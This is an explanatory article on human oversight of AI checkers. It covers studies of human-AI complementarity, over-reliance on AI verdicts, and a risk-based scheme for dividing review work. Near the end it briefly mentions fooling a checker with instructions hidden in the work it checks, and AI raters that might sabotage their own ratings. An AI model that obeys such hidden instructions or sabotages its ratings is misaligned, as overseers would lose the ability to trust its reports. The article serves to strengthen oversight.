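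Later research has found savings on other tasks. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that when the task was to pick the best few items from a list, correcting a cheap judge's bias was better value than paying for a leading model, unless the user needed to find nearly all of the best items.

### What happens when people and AI work together

Instead of checking a sample separately, a company could show the AI's verdict to a reviewer and let her decide, ideally accepting its good advice and rejecting the rest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

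The result depended on which of them was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, adding it improved on both. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone. One research group used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
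| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the people who are good at a task are also the ones who know when to overrule the AI. This fits the results for CriticGPT, in which raters liked its critiques no better after a contractor edited them.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The 2026 update covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern: people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain than the first. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this could reflect other differences between the experiments.

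### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

Google DeepMind tried dividing fact-checking between people and an AI according to confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes of several people.

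The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of its answers that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of human checkers. Using the human verdicts on those sentences, about 15% of the total, and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

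The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning. Those who saw the verdict, evidence and reasoning were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Seeing AI arguments for both sides did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help either.

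The most useful version showed only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, and left people to draw the conclusion. When the AI's own verdict was right, this raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided people. Taking the majority vote of people with this help raised accuracy across all the sentences to 91.3%.

That figure may make the results look slightly better than they are. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, and some participants had taken part in earlier rounds. The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, people working without help were more accurate than before, the search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy, and seeing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company therefore has to keep testing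 whether the help it gives human checkers still improves their accuracy.

### Confident mistakes

Two follow-up studies found that dividing work by confidence helps much less on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions from eight datasets, covering science, long documents and deception. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little help in deciding which questions to give to people.

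*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and an AI on 3,957 items closer to the work of overseeing AI, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Small groups of people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But even the best way of dividing the work between them in each set-up was, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

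In one study, people who had help from an AI were less useful as checkers of its answers. On the items that the AI got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time. People who saw its three most likely answers were right only 20.6% of the time, even though the researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden the AI's confidence. Because of how the study assigned people to conditions, it can't prove that the help caused the drop. The participants were paid online raters, and specialists might resist bad suggestions better.

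The study supports keeping people involved. The mistakes of a person and an AI were less correlated (0.41) than those of two AI models from different companies (0.60). But a person can correct an AI's mistakes only if she sees the cases it got wrong and forms her own view of them.

### Dividing the work

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an action. A company could add the checker's confidence and divide the work like this:

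| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | AI checks; people read a random sample later | AI checks before the action; people decide the doubtful cases and read a random sample |
| Large loss | AI checks; people promptly review the doubtful cases and read a larger random sample | A person approves every action, however confident the checker is |

The checker's confidence does not affect how much humans check in the bottom right-hand corner, because a confident mistake there could be disastrous. Elsewhere, confidence is useful only if the checker is less accurate when it is less confident, which the company has to test. The random sample must include cases where the checker was confident, or nobody will find its confident mistakes.

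An agent might take 10,000 actions a week, of which 100 could do serious, permanent harm. A person decides whether to allow those 100 and another 300 that the checker is unsure about, then reads 200 chosen at random from the remaining 9,600. She reviews 600 actions a week, or 6% of the total. After three weeks, her random sample contains 600 actions, enough for the kind of estimate described above.

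### When people could check less

A company could reasonably reduce this 6% if it had measured the checker's miss rate on its own current work. A benchmark score is a poor substitute because the company's work and its errors may differ from the benchmark's. Even a small measurement can be useful. Iyengar used small sets of labelled attempts to decide how to divide a computing budget between producing answers and checking them. On new tasks, the resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice, though he tested this on public benchmarks with known answers.

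The checker should also fail on different cases from the system it checks. A sample of 600 cases can reveal common shared mistakes, but it probably won't include one that both systems make once in 50,000 cases. For errors that rare, a company has to rely on differences it can build in, such as giving the checker different evidence.

Random samples also reveal little about how well the checker withstands attacks. A checker that misses only 0.5% of ordinary errors might still accept anything that contains a particular sentence. Before people reduce their own checking, somebody needs to try to fool the checker, including by hiding instructions to it in the work it checks.

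The company has to repeat these measurements whenever either model changes. A better system may make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to catch, as GPT-4o's faulty programs were harder for standard tests to catch. A new checker may be better on average and still miss errors the old one caught.

The Singapore Consensus treats these conditions as achievable and recommends that developers use agents' performance data to decide when people can stop approving each action. Anthropic has already moved most approvals in Claude Code from people to a classifier, which had caught far more dangerous commands than people did in a test.

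The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case are more sceptical. They object that DeepMind asserted, without demonstrating, that people would oversee AI systems inside the company at least as well as they oversee employees. They expect oversight of AI to be worse in practice, because the number of people checking is unlikely to keep up with AI's output, and people look less carefully as they come to trust it. Bodkin and colleagues add that they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods, such as debate, in its products or operations.

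Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary, partly because human values change and capable AI raters might sabotage their own ratings. Even if AI takes over the rating, they expect people to help train and test the raters. They also expect that as AI improves, it will be harder to find experts who can supply the correct verdicts these tests require. A company can measure a checker's miss rate on payments or short programs today. But if its experts could no longer tell good work from bad, they could read 600 accepted items and still not know how many errors the checker had missed.
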